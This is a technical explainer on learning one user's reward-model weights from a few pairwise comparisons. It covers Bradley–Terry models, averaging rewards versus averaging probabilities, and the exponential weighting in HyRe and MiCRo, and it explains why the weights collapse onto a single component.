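# Personalizing reward weights from a few comparisons when no candidate reward fits the user

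## Learning one user's reward weights from a few comparisons

Reward personalization adapts a language model to one person's tastes. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgements of a model's responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model. The reward model is a function r that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y), which should be higher the more people like the response. The developers then train the language model towards high-scoring responses, or have it write several and keep the one with the highest score.

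Most of these judgements are pairwise comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To get from picks to numbers, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model the chance that a person picks y over y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

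The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, +1 gives 0.73, +2 gives 0.88 and +4 gives 0.98. A negative margin gives 1 minus the probability for the matching positive margin, so −2 gives 0.12. The loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person picked. With a margin of +1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if they pick the other. Fitting a reward model means finding the reward function with the lowest total loss over all the comparisons.

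Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's preferences and fits one reward function. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system must tell users apart to do better than always giving the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of users every time, or sampling answers in proportion to their popularity, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

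### Fixed components, personal weights

Users don't provide enough data to train a separate reward model for each person. Training one typically takes thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), and no ordinary user will provide that many. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) also considers it impractical to store even a small add-on set of parameters for every user. A separate model trained on the few comparisons a real person supplies overfits, as *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out, while a single shared model doesn't capture individual preferences.

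A middle course is to keep K reward functions fixed and learn only how much each one counts for this user. These fixed functions are the reward components, r₁ to r_K. The user's own reward is their weighted sum:

r_user(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y),

with every weight at least zero and all the weights summing to one. A new user then adds K − 1 free numbers to the system, where a new neural network would add millions. That suits the size of the evidence, since one pick between two responses carries at most one bit of information. It is also cheap. The components score each response once, no network needs retraining, and the search for the weights with the lowest total loss is a convex problem, so a standard solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

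The components can come from several sources. In HyRe, the method in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), they are ensemble heads, many output layers on one shared network, all trained on the same pooled comparisons and differing because of their random starting points. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses mixture components, which it obtains by assuming that pooled comparisons come from K hidden subgroups and fitting one reward function to each. Components can also be named attributes, and *ENCORE* (2025) lists helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity as typical ones. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a basis, a set of functions fitted jointly with the weights of many earlier users and then frozen when a new user arrives. *PAL* (2024) similarly represents each user as a weighted average of K prototype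 users.

The meaning of a weight depends on where its component came from. A weight of 0.4 on "verbosity" describes the user, who could confirm or deny it, whereas the same weight on the seventeenth head of an ensemble means only that the head's scores have matched the user's picks so far.

### Averaging rewards and averaging probabilities

"Weighting the components" can refer to two calculations. One averages the rewards and applies the logistic function to the result. The other applies the logistic function to each component's margin and averages the resulting probabilities.

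If two components have equal weights and their margins on a pair of responses are +4 and −2, the average margin is +1, so averaging rewards gives a probability of 0.73. Averaging the components' separate probabilities, 0.98 and 0.12, gives 0.55. With the same weights, components and responses, the first calculation predicts a fairly clear preference and the second predicts a nearly even split.

The gap arises because the logistic function flattens out. Once a component's probability is near 1, increasing the margin barely changes it, so no component can contribute more than its weight when probabilities are averaged. If rewards are averaged instead, one very large margin can outweigh all the others. The scale of the rewards therefore matters a good deal, and *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward on separate data before combining them.

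Statisticians call the two calculations linear and logarithmic pooling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin equals the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), so averaging rewards is the same as averaging log-odds, which is logarithmic pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a very low probability from one source lowers the pooled probability much more under logarithmic pooling than under linear pooling.

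Whether to average probabilities or rewards depends on how the user chooses. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies on each occasion and the observer does not know which. That describes a user who judges by accuracy on some days and by warmth on others. Averaging rewards is correct for a user who weighs accuracy against warmth in every choice, because that user has one summed reward.

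For example, the first component might score three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, at 4, 0 and 2, and the second might score them at 2, 4 and 0.

| Pair | Margin, first component | Margin, second component | Probability from averaged rewards | Average of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +4 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| B over C | −2 | +4 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| A over C | +2 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

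Both calculations pick the same winner in every row, so a test that counts only correct predictions could not tell them apart. Tammet and colleagues report the same about their own rules, several of which give quite different probabilities but the same decision at a cut-off of one half. With more components, the two calculations can pick different winners. Margins of +4, −1.5 and −1.5 with equal weights give 0.58 from averaged rewards and 0.45 from averaged probabilities.

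Most reward personalization methods average rewards, including HyRe, LoRe, and the reward factorization of Shenfeld and colleagues. MiCRo averages probabilities instead. Most of the statistical literature on model averaging also covers averaging probabilities, and its theorems do not carry over unchanged to a system that averages rewards.

### How the components can fit a user, or fail to

The convex hull of the components is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With two components it is the line segment between them, and with three it is a triangle. Where a user's reward lies relative to this set limits what any method for learning weights can achieve, and there are four possibilities.

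A user's preferences may match one component exactly. In the example, a user who matches the first component picks A over B 98% of the time and B over C 12% of the time. The right weights for this user are 1 and 0, so moving all the weight onto one component is correct.

A user's reward may match no single component and still lie in the components' convex hull, meaning it is a weighted average of them. For example, a user who weights both components equally picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The equal average of the two components reproduces these rates exactly, while neither component alone comes close.

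The user may lie outside the hull. Both components score A two points above C, so every weighted average does too, and every set of weights predicts that the user will pick A over C 88% of the time. No number of comparisons can make the weights fit someone who prefers C. Ordinary tastes can also put a user outside the hull. Someone who dislikes what a component rewards, such as length, would need a negative weight, which Barreto and colleagues permit but the simplex rule (non-negative weights that sum to one) excludes. A user can also be outside just by being less consistent than the components imply. Someone with the first component's tastes but half its margins would pick A over C 73% of the time. Shen, Wu and colleagues handle this by fitting one extra number, which divides the margin and so sets how noisy the user's choices are.

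Finally, the rule that links reward to choice may be wrong, in which case no reward function describes the user. One example is the person who judges by one component on some occasions and by the other on the rest. They pick A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, margins must add up. A probability of 0.55 corresponds to a margin of about 0.2, so the margin between A and C should be about 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60, far below 0.88. Shen, Yao and colleagues prove a related general result: when choices come from a mixture of subgroups, the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model cannot fall below a certain level, however flexible its reward function, and that level rises as the subgroups differ more. But this same user is well inside the hull for a system that averages probabilities, so whether the link is wrong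 depends partly on which average the system takes.

The link can also fail because people get tired or favour whichever response they read first. In their simulations, Shen, Wu and colleagues had a language model play the user, showed it every pair in both orders, and discarded ties and any pick that changed with the order. This removes some of the choices most likely to break the Bradley–Terry assumption, but the same filter can't be applied to a real user who sees each pair only once.

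The best direct evidence on the hull comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 100 variations of a prompt, each of which made a language model score moral scenarios or films somewhat differently, and looked for the weighted average of these scores closest to a target set. Compared with the best single variation, the best average with weights summing to one cut the squared error by about 52% on the moral scenarios and 71% on the films. Equal weights did poorly, and on the films they did worse than the best single variation. In a test on survey respondents, non-negative combinations of nine language models' answers also beat the best single model.

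These results make the in-hull case plausible as an approximation. They do not show that a handful of comparisons would be enough to find the right weights, because the researchers fitted the weights to numerical scores on hundreds of scenarios. The targets were also easier to fit than a real person's judgments would be. For the moral scenarios, the target was the same language model's scores under the original prompt, and the 100 variations only rephrased that prompt. For the films, the target was the average rating of many viewers, which is likely to be smoother than any one viewer's taste.

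A benchmark's design can place every user in the hull of the candidate rewards without anyone remarking on it. The simulated users in PersonalLLM are weighted sums of ten existing reward models, with weights drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way of drawing non-negative numbers that sum to one), so every user lies in the hull of those ten models. Zollo and colleagues note that a very low setting of the distribution's one parameter makes users cluster tightly around the individual models, which is nearly the one-component case. If a method uses the ten models as its components, its results on these users do not show how well it works for people outside the hull. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulated users represent real people accurately.

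### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Statistics has its own vocabulary for whether the truth is among the candidates. M stands for the list of candidate models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, set out three situations, following earlier work by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith:

- M-closed: the process that generated the data is one of the models on the list, though nobody knows which.
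- M-complete: the true model exists and is not on the list, and the analyst works with the list anyway because it is easier to compute with or to explain.
- M-open: the true model is not on the list, and the analyst cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate by the probability that it alone generated all the data. Yao and colleagues say this is appropriate only in the M-closed situation, where the true model is among the candidates.

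Learning from a real user is almost always an M-open problem, since nobody can write down how a person picks one paragraph over another. The M-complete case arises mostly in experiments, where a researcher builds a simulated user from a hidden scoring formula and so knows the true formula, but deliberately leaves it out of the candidate rewards.

Whether the problem is M-closed also depends on which candidate rewards are on the list. Suppose a user weighs two components equally. The user's true reward is missing from a list of just the two components, but it is on a list of every weighted average of the two, which makes the problem M-closed. Adding weighted averages helps users whose rewards lie inside the hull of the components, but not users outside it. Much of the disagreement between methods for learning weights comes from this choice of list.

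### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on personalization use the word "calibrated" for two properties that have little to do with each other.

A system's predictions of a user's choices are calibrated if, when it gives a response a 70% chance, the user picks that response about 70% of the time. Ten comparisons from one user are too few to check this, so researchers have to pool comparisons across users. Pooling can hide that the system is overconfident about some users and underconfident about others.

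The second concerns the weights, for which a method may report an interval as well as a single value, for instance that the weight on verbosity lies between 0.1 and 0.5 with 90% probability. Such intervals are calibrated if they contain the best weights as often as stated, which is nine times in ten for a 90% interval. The best weights are those with the lowest expected loss on future comparisons. They reproduce the user's own reward if the user is in the hull, and otherwise only approximate it.

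Checking whether intervals contain the best weights requires knowing those weights, so in practice it is done with simulated users. Shen, Wu and colleagues report that their 90% intervals for the weights divided by the noise number contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. They generated the simulated users from the method's own model and prior (the distribution of weights it assumes before seeing data), so the figures apply to users for whom every assumption holds. Intervals from the prior alone did about as well and were about as wide, so good coverage at this stage doesn't show that the method has learned much about the user.

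A system can have one property without the other. If the order of the two responses is random, a system that always answers "50%" makes perfectly calibrated predictions that contain no information about what the user likes. Conversely, suppose a user in the hull of the two example components has only compared A with C. Every choice of weights predicts 0.88 for that pair, so the prediction is right, but the comparisons contain no information about the weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons inform the weights only along directions in which the components' margins differ, so the number of comparisons alone does not determine how uncertain the weights remain.

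## Exponential weighting of reward components, step by step

Once the components are fixed, exponential weighting is the usual way to turn a user's few picks into K weights. It adds up each component's loss on the user's comparisons, takes the exponential of the negative of that total, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) credits the algorithm to Vovk in 1990 and lists its other names, multiplicative weights and Hedge. HyRe and MiCRo both use it, with different losses and very different temperatures.

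### Hypothesis Reweighting

HyRe, short for Hypothesis Reweighting, does most of its computation before any user arrives. Lee and colleagues start with a pretrained reward model of 2 or 8 billion parameters and attach 100 small output heads. Each head is the sum of two small networks. One has random parameters that never change, and the other learns to make the sum fit the training comparisons. Since the random network differs from head to head, the heads score new responses differently. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the 100 heads add about 550,000 parameters in total, or 0.03%.

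Adapting to a new user or task then takes four steps:

1. Collect N labelled pairs of responses, typically 1 to 10.
2. Run every head on every pair and count the pairs that head k ranks the wrong way round. This count is its cumulative 0–1 loss, L_k.
3. Set the weights to w_k = exp(−L_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−L_j/τ), where τ is the temperature. HyRe uses τ = 1.
4. Score new responses with the weighted average of the heads' rewards.

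At temperature 1, each mistake multiplies a head's weight by e^(−1), about 0.37, before rescaling. Three heads that make 0, 1 and 2 mistakes get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update needs one pass through the network and no further training.

### The Hedge update in MiCRo

MiCRo gets its weights from a router, a small network that reads the prompt together with a sentence about what the user wants, such as clear and easy instructions. The router outputs one weight per component. To train it, Shen, Yao and colleagues need a target set of weights for each labelled comparison, and they choose the weights f that minimize

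Σ_k f_k L_k + τ KL(f ‖ ω).

Here L_k is component k's log loss on that comparison and ω is the set of weights the router currently gives. KL(f ‖ ω) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k f_k log(f_k/ω_k), which is zero when f equals ω and grows as the two move apart. The first term favours components with low loss, the second penalizes any change from the current weights, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

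f_k = ω_k exp(−L_k/τ) / Σ_j ω_j exp(−L_j/τ).

This is because the objective equals τ Σ_k f_k log[f_k / (ω_k exp(−L_k/τ))]. Apart from a constant, this is τ times the divergence between f and the values ω_k exp(−L_k/τ) rescaled to sum to one, so it is smallest when f equals those rescaled values. If ω is uniform and L_k is the total loss over N comparisons, the solution is HyRe's formula.

The router then learns to reproduce these targets. Shen, Yao and colleagues set τ to 0.001 on one dataset and 0.0001 on another. At 0.001, if one component's log loss is just 0.01 lower than another's, its relative weight grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Each target therefore puts nearly all the weight on the component with the lowest loss on that comparison. In effect, the router learns how often each component has the lowest loss for a given kind of request. Reward scale also matters, because the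 component with the largest margin in favour of the chosen response has the lowest log loss on that comparison. A component with large margins can often become the target without being the most accurate.

### When the update is Bayes' rule

Suppose the user is exactly one of the K components, each equally likely at the start. The probability component k gives to all the user's picks is the product of its probabilities for each pick, which equals exp(−L_k) by the definition of log loss. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting probability of 1/K and rescales. Exponential weighting with log loss and temperature 1 therefore gives the Bayesian probability that each component is the user, and these probabilities are the weights of Bayesian model averaging. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) give the same result in *Bayesian Ensembling*, using the online learning term Hedge for exponential weighting,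 with a learning rate of 1.

In the earlier example, the two components have margins of +4 and −2 for A over B, and −2 and +4 for B over C. If the user picks A over B, the weights become 0.89 and 0.11. If the user then picks B over C, the weights return to 0.50 and 0.50. These final weights mean that the user's reward is equally likely to be either component, not that the user gives both components equal importance. However, a user who did give them equal importance would make these two picks 53% of the time.

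HyRe uses 0–1 loss by default. Lee and colleagues contrast this with updates that use a likelihood, a formula for the probability of each pick, but the two differ less than they seem to. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that exponential weighting is ordinary Bayesian updating only if the loss is a scaled log loss for some likelihood, apart from an added term that is the same for every candidate. Their test is whether exp(−loss/τ), summed over all possible outcomes, gives the same total for every candidate.

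Under 0–1 loss, every head has a loss of 0 on one of the two possible choices and 1 on the other, so e^(−loss/τ) sums to 1 + e^(−1/τ) for every head. Dividing by this total gives the implied likelihood. At temperature 1, the response that a head ranks higher has probability 0.73 and the other has 0.27. Because the total is the same for every head, HyRe's default is Bayesian model averaging under the assumption that the user follows one head and contradicts it in 27% of comparisons, regardless of the head's margin.

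Log loss passes the test at temperature 1 but generally fails at other temperatures. At temperature 2, for example, the total is 1.13 for a component with a margin of 4 and 1.28 for one with a margin of 2. When the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the weights as a randomized decision rule. Each weight is the probability of choosing that candidate, and the weights are set to keep the expected loss low without moving far from the starting weights.

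### How much coherence settles

The general theory behind these updates, called generalized Bayesian updating, comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. It applies when the analyst can say how badly each value of a quantity fits the data (the loss) but has no trustworthy model of how the data arose. Their main requirement is coherence, which means that updating on one observation and then on another must give the same result as updating on both together. They choose the new beliefs that minimize the expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the old beliefs, and they prove that coherence forces the penalty to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By the same algebra as in MiCRo, the new beliefs are then proportional to the old ones times exp(−loss).

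Lee and colleagues cite this theorem when they call HyRe "the unique coherent way to update ensemble weights from a loss function". The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it does not determine the temperature or which things to weight.

Dividing every loss by the same τ keeps the update coherent, because the exponentials of two losses still multiply to give the exponential of their sum. Bissiri and colleagues say that the loss can take an arbitrary multiplier, and they discuss several ways to choose it, such as matching the resulting intervals to ordinary confidence intervals or deciding how many observations the prior should count as. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) examines, axiom by axiom, a related update that uses degrees of possibility instead of probabilities. The axiom that a larger loss never makes a candidate more plausible determines the sign of the learning rate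 but not its size.

According to *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017), too high a learning rate makes beliefs too concentrated, which overstates what the data show. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) notes that the rate can substantially change the uncertainty an analyst reports. In HyRe, a temperature of 1 implies that users contradict their reward head 27% of the time, and a temperature of 0.5 implies 12%. Choosing between those figures requires knowledge of the users.

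The theorem also applies to beliefs about any quantity. HyRe's algorithm applies it to beliefs about which head is best, but Lee and colleagues' general formula describes beliefs about the whole set of weights. Taken literally, that formula scores every possible mixture by the loss of its combined prediction, then weights the mixtures exponentially. This update is just as coherent as the algorithm's but gives different answers.

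The table shows the first component's weight after the user picks A over B once. Both updates start from uniform beliefs, and the last column gives the average weight across all mixtures of the two rewards.

| Loss | Temperature | Weighting the components | Weighting the mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Log loss | 2 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 0–1 loss | 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

All six numbers come from coherent updates on the same pick. With coherent updates, the order and grouping of the comparisons don't affect the result once a developer has chosen the loss, the temperature and the candidates. That is useful in a system that receives feedback one click at a time, but it isn't a reason to prefer 0.89 to 0.63.

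### Weights for one component, output from a mixture

HyRe and MiCRo judge each component by its own performance, then use the weights to combine all of them. This approach suits the problems Hedge was designed for, in which a decision-maker spreads a stake over K experts and loses the weighted average of their losses, so each expert can be judged by its own losses alone.

The guarantees for Hedge reflect that setting. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states the standard guarantee: with uniform starting weights, 0–1 loss and T rounds, the weighted average of the experts' losses, summed over all rounds, exceeds the total loss of the best expert by at most log(K)/η + ηT/8, where η is the learning rate, 1/τ. For HyRe's 100 heads, temperature 1 and ten comparisons, the bound on this excess is 5.9 mistakes. The best choice of η lowers it to 4.8, which is still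 nearly half of the comparisons, so the guarantee is of very little use at the scale of one user's feedback.

Log loss has a stronger guarantee if the system averages probabilities. Waxman and colleagues show that the total log loss of Bayesian model averaging exceeds that of the best component by at most log(K), or 4.6 for 100 heads, however many comparisons there are. But both guarantees are relative to the best single component, so neither limits how far the result can fall short of the best mixture.

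Lee and colleagues acknowledge the single-component assumption, writing that, for practical purposes, one can think of the best model as one of the K heads. But they present HyRe's continuous weights as an improvement over selecting a single head.

MiCRo's objective doesn't match its assumption about users. Shen, Yao and colleagues assume that a user's preferences are a convex combination of the K subgroups' preferences. The log loss of such a combination is −log Σ_k f_k p_k, where f_k is the weight on component k and p_k is the probability that component k gives to the user's pick. Their objective instead contains Σ_k f_k (−log p_k), the weighted average of the separate losses. By Jensen's inequality, this average is an upper bound on the loss of the combination, as they point out. But the bound is linear in the weights, so it always reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of possible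 weights, where one component has all the weight. Only the penalty for moving away from the previous weights keeps some weight on the other components.

The weighted average of the components' losses can be much higher than the loss of the averaged reward. Suppose the user weighs the two example components equally, and half the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C. Each component alone has an expected log loss of 1.34 per comparison, so the weighted average of the two losses is 1.34 for every choice of weights, and the linear objective gives no indication of which mixture is best. The loss of the averaged reward falls from 1.34 when all the weight is on one component to 0.58 at equal weights. Exponential weighting does not respond to that improvement, and chance differences in the user's picks will eventually push the weights towards one component or the other.

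HyRe's default 0–1 loss is also inconsistent with the averaged reward, because the loss depends only on which response a head ranks higher, while the averaged reward also depends on the size of the margin. In the earlier example of three equally weighted components with margins of +4, −1.5 and −1.5, suppose the user picks the response that the last two rank higher. Two of the three components are right, but the averaged reward is wrong. Log loss avoids this inconsistency because it is convex in the margin, so the averaged reward's log loss is never higher than the weighted average of the components' log losses.

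### HyRe's accuracy

Lee and colleagues' main test uses RewardBench, a suite of preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. They treat each dataset as a separate target, give HyRe N labelled pairs from it, and measure how often the weighted reward ranks the better response first. For the last two rows of the table, they chose the head or the weights using the test data, so those rows are upper limits.

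| Overall accuracy (%) | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Uniform weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, N = 1 | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, N = 5 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, N = 10 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best single head | 91.8 | 96.4 |
| Best weights | 93.1 | 97.2 |

At 2B, using one labelled pair lowered accuracy more than it raised it, compared with uniform weights. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 92.4% on ordinary chat and from 87.4% to 85.1% on safety, but rose from 89.8% to 92.5% on reasoning. With five pairs, HyRe beat the original model by 0.1 points. Some of the feedback only recovers accuracy lost in the switch to an ensemble, and on the harder chat questions HyRe with ten pairs still trailed the original model, at 74.7% against 77.2%. The 8B results are more encouraging, with a small gain at every step and no initial loss.

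The upper limits help show how much the mismatch lowers accuracy. At 2B, HyRe with ten pairs was 2.1 points below the best single head, and the best weights were another 1.3 points above that head. At 8B, the gaps were 1.4 and 0.8 points. The figures for the best weights are probably more inflated, since a search over 100 weights can fit the test data more closely than a choice among 100 heads. So with ten examples, the difficulty of finding good heads seems to lower accuracy more than the focus on single heads does.

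Lee and colleagues also compared HyRe with a method that chooses the ensemble weights by convex optimization. With 40 labelled examples each, HyRe reached 87.7% and convex optimization reached 84.5%. A majority vote of the heads, which uses no labelled examples, reached 83.7%. An oracle version of the convex optimization scored 89.5%, so better weights existed than the ones the optimizer found from 40 examples. This is one optimizer on one benchmark, but it shows that fitting a mixture directly is not automatically better when data are scarce.

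Letting the system choose which pairs to label made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried two criteria that favour pairs on which the heads are uncertain or disagree. After one pair, both gave 84.3%, compared with 84.4% for uniform weights and a point below random selection. After 40 pairs, they beat random selection by 0.2 and 0.9 points.

Most of the "users" in these experiments are datasets. The wider evaluation covers 32 of them, including five reading levels for explanations and ten synthetic personas, alongside RewardBench subsets on subjects such as refusals. Many RewardBench subsets have one standard that nearly everyone would accept, such as whether a piece of code works, so weighting the heads for them mostly means finding the heads that are good at the task. A person's taste may be less consistent from one prompt to the next.

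The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets come closer to a real conflict of preferences, because people labelled both and the two standards can favour different responses. Given examples of harmlessness, HyRe raised accuracy on that dataset from 50.9% to 57.7%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.3% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning the whole model on harmlessness raised accuracy there to 73.3%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%. Reweighting achieved less than a third of fine-tuning's gain on harmlessness.

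Mixing examples from two tasks lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues combined pairs from a mathematics dataset with pairs about harmless requests that a model should answer. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.6% with no mathematics examples and 98.9% when one example in ten was from mathematics, close to the 99.7% for mathematics alone. Accuracy on the harmless requests stayed between 84.2% and 88.3% across all the mixtures. This suggests that heads which were good at one task were seldom bad at the other, so this pair of tasks is an easy case for combining two standards.

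### 0–1 loss or log loss

On three RewardBench subsets, Lee and colleagues compared their default with log loss, which they call cross-entropy.

| Accuracy (%) | Uniform weights | Log loss, N = 1 | 0–1 loss, N = 1 | Log loss, N = 10 | 0–1 loss, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 58.6 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| XSTest, should respond | 82.8 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| Refusals | 88.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 95.2 |

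With one example, log loss did better than 0–1 loss on two subsets and matched it on the third. This may be because a single right-or-wrong verdict sorts the heads into only two groups, while log loss also uses the size of each margin. From five examples on, 0–1 loss did better on all three. On Do Not Answer, log loss was no better with ten examples than with one. Results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points for 0–1 loss on that subset at ten examples.

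Lee and colleagues' explanation is that log loss has no upper limit, so one mislabelled or unusual example can nearly eliminate a head. A head with a margin of 10 in the wrong direction has a log loss of about 10 on a single pair, the same as ten mistakes under 0–1 loss.

Both versions used temperature 1, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of its scale. If the heads' margins are too large, log loss at temperature 1 changes the weights too much after every pick, and a higher temperature might correct much of that. The result supports HyRe's default over log loss at the same temperature, but it doesn't show that right-or-wrong scores are better evidence than margins, and it would be odd if discarding the margins helped in general.

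### Temperature and number of heads

Lee and colleagues also varied HyRe's temperature, using the 2B model and averaging over ten RewardBench subsets. With 0–1 loss, each temperature implies a likelihood for the user's choices. The second column of the table adds the rate at which a user would contradict the best head under that likelihood.

| Temperature | Implied rate of contradiction | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 |
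|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 92.85 | 92.97 | 93.09 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92.79 | 93.12 | 93.54 |
| 1 | 27% | 92.73 | 93.12 | 93.72 |
| 2 | 38% | 92.56 | 92.97 | 93.50 |
| 5 | 45% | 92.58 | 92.85 | 93.24 |

The confidence intervals are about 0.3 points either way, so temperature hardly matters up to five examples. By twenty, the lowest and highest temperatures are clearly worse than those in the middle. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results at low temperatures to the weights collapsing onto a single head. After one comparison, all the heads that ranked the pair correctly have the same loss and share the weight equally, so this collapse cannot happen yet. A very low temperature then removes only the heads that were wrong, which works well enough. As comparisons accumulate, ties become rarer, and low temperatures put the weight on very few heads.

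This evidence supports a temperature of 1 as a reasonable default, but it comes from datasets with fairly consistent labels. Under the Bayesian reading, a person whose choices often contradict even their best-matching head would need a higher temperature.

Adding heads also improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming by about 25 heads. With 5 heads, accuracy rose from 89.9% under uniform weights to 90.9% after twenty examples. With 100 heads, it rose from 92.4% to 93.7%. Going from 5 heads to 100 without any feedback therefore added 2.5 points, about twice as much as twenty labelled examples added to the full ensemble. Much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging out the heads' errors, and any rule that concentrates the weights loses some of that benefit.

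At its default temperature, HyRe still averages over many heads. After twenty examples, the effective number of heads, which Lee and colleagues define as the exponential of the entropy of the weights, averaged 43 out of 100. It ranged from 22 on a set of deliberately misleading instructions, where the heads disagreed most, to 76 on C++ programming.

### MiCRo's results

Shen, Yao and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings on five attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and on RPR, which has nine criteria such as clarity, creativity and humour. Each attribute stood in for a user. They trained the router on 50 comparisons per attribute, each with a sentence describing the attribute. For comparison, they also used HyRe's method to calculate weights for both MiCRo's heads and a HyRe-style ensemble, from 16 labelled test pairs per attribute.

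| Components | Source of the weights | HelpSteer2 (%) | RPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | None | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| HyRe-style ensemble | HyRe | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| MiCRo heads | MiCRo's router | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| MiCRo heads | HyRe | 78.8 | 89.7 |
| MiCRo heads | Best head for each attribute | 81.1 | 92.1 |

The choice of components mattered more than the weighting method. With HyRe's weighting method held fixed, replacing the HyRe-style ensemble with MiCRo's heads added 21.5 points on RPR and 5.5 on HelpSteer2. With MiCRo's heads held fixed, replacing the router with HyRe's weights added 7.5 points on RPR and 0.5 on HelpSteer2. The router has a harder task because it must work from a description, without labelled pairs from the test data. It can therefore serve a user who has made no comparisons yet, but its accuracy doesn't measure how well a method can learn weights from one person's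 comparisons.

The router also had an advantage when the heads were trained on other data. With heads trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RPR, MiCRo reached 81.3%, against 77.5% for a single reward model. With heads trained on a collection of about 700,000 comparisons, the lead shrank to 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%).

The router did badly on some criteria. For creativity it scored 62.9%, below the single reward model's 68.1%, although one of its heads alone scored 90.3%. Tripling the training examples for each attribute raised the router's accuracy to only 66.7%. RPR's test sets contain 53 to 104 pairs per criterion, so one pair moves a score by one or two points, far too little to explain a gap this large.

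The best single heads have the highest averages in the table, partly because the researchers picked them using the test data. The test also favours them because each simulated user cares about one criterion and MiCRo's heads are highly specialized. One head ranks every pair correctly for clarity but only a third of them for creativity, while another scores 90% for creativity and 28% for clarity. Putting most of the weight on one head is therefore usually right. Someone who wants answers to be both clear and creative would need a mixture of the two heads, but the test includes no such user.

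## Why the weights collapse onto one component and overstate their certainty

Exponential weighting can at first give a mixture to a user who needs one, but as comparisons accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to one component, however badly it describes the user. After only ten comparisons, the weights often imply far more certainty than the evidence warrants, and they sometimes favour the worse component.

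### How a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in weight

Dividing one exponential weight by another removes the rescaling. With uniform starting weights, any two components j and k satisfy

log(w_j / w_k) = (L_k − L_j) / τ,

where L is a component's cumulative loss and τ is the temperature. Comparisons on which the two components have the same loss leave the ratio unchanged. Every other comparison moves it.

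If component j's loss is lower by μ per comparison on average, the expected log ratio of the weights after n comparisons is nμ/τ, so the ratio grows exponentially. At temperature 1, an average difference of only 0.1 gives a ratio of about 2.7 after 10 comparisons and 22,000 after 100. At temperature 10, the same ratios take ten times as many comparisons, but no fixed temperature stops the growth. This is why the lowest temperatures did badly in HyRe's tests once there were twenty examples.

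Under log loss, the weights collapse onto the component whose choice probabilities are closest to the user's in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A component's average log loss is this divergence plus the unpredictability of the user's own choices, which is the same for every component. Yao and colleagues describe the same limit for Bayesian model averaging (BMA) whenever the true model is missing from the list.

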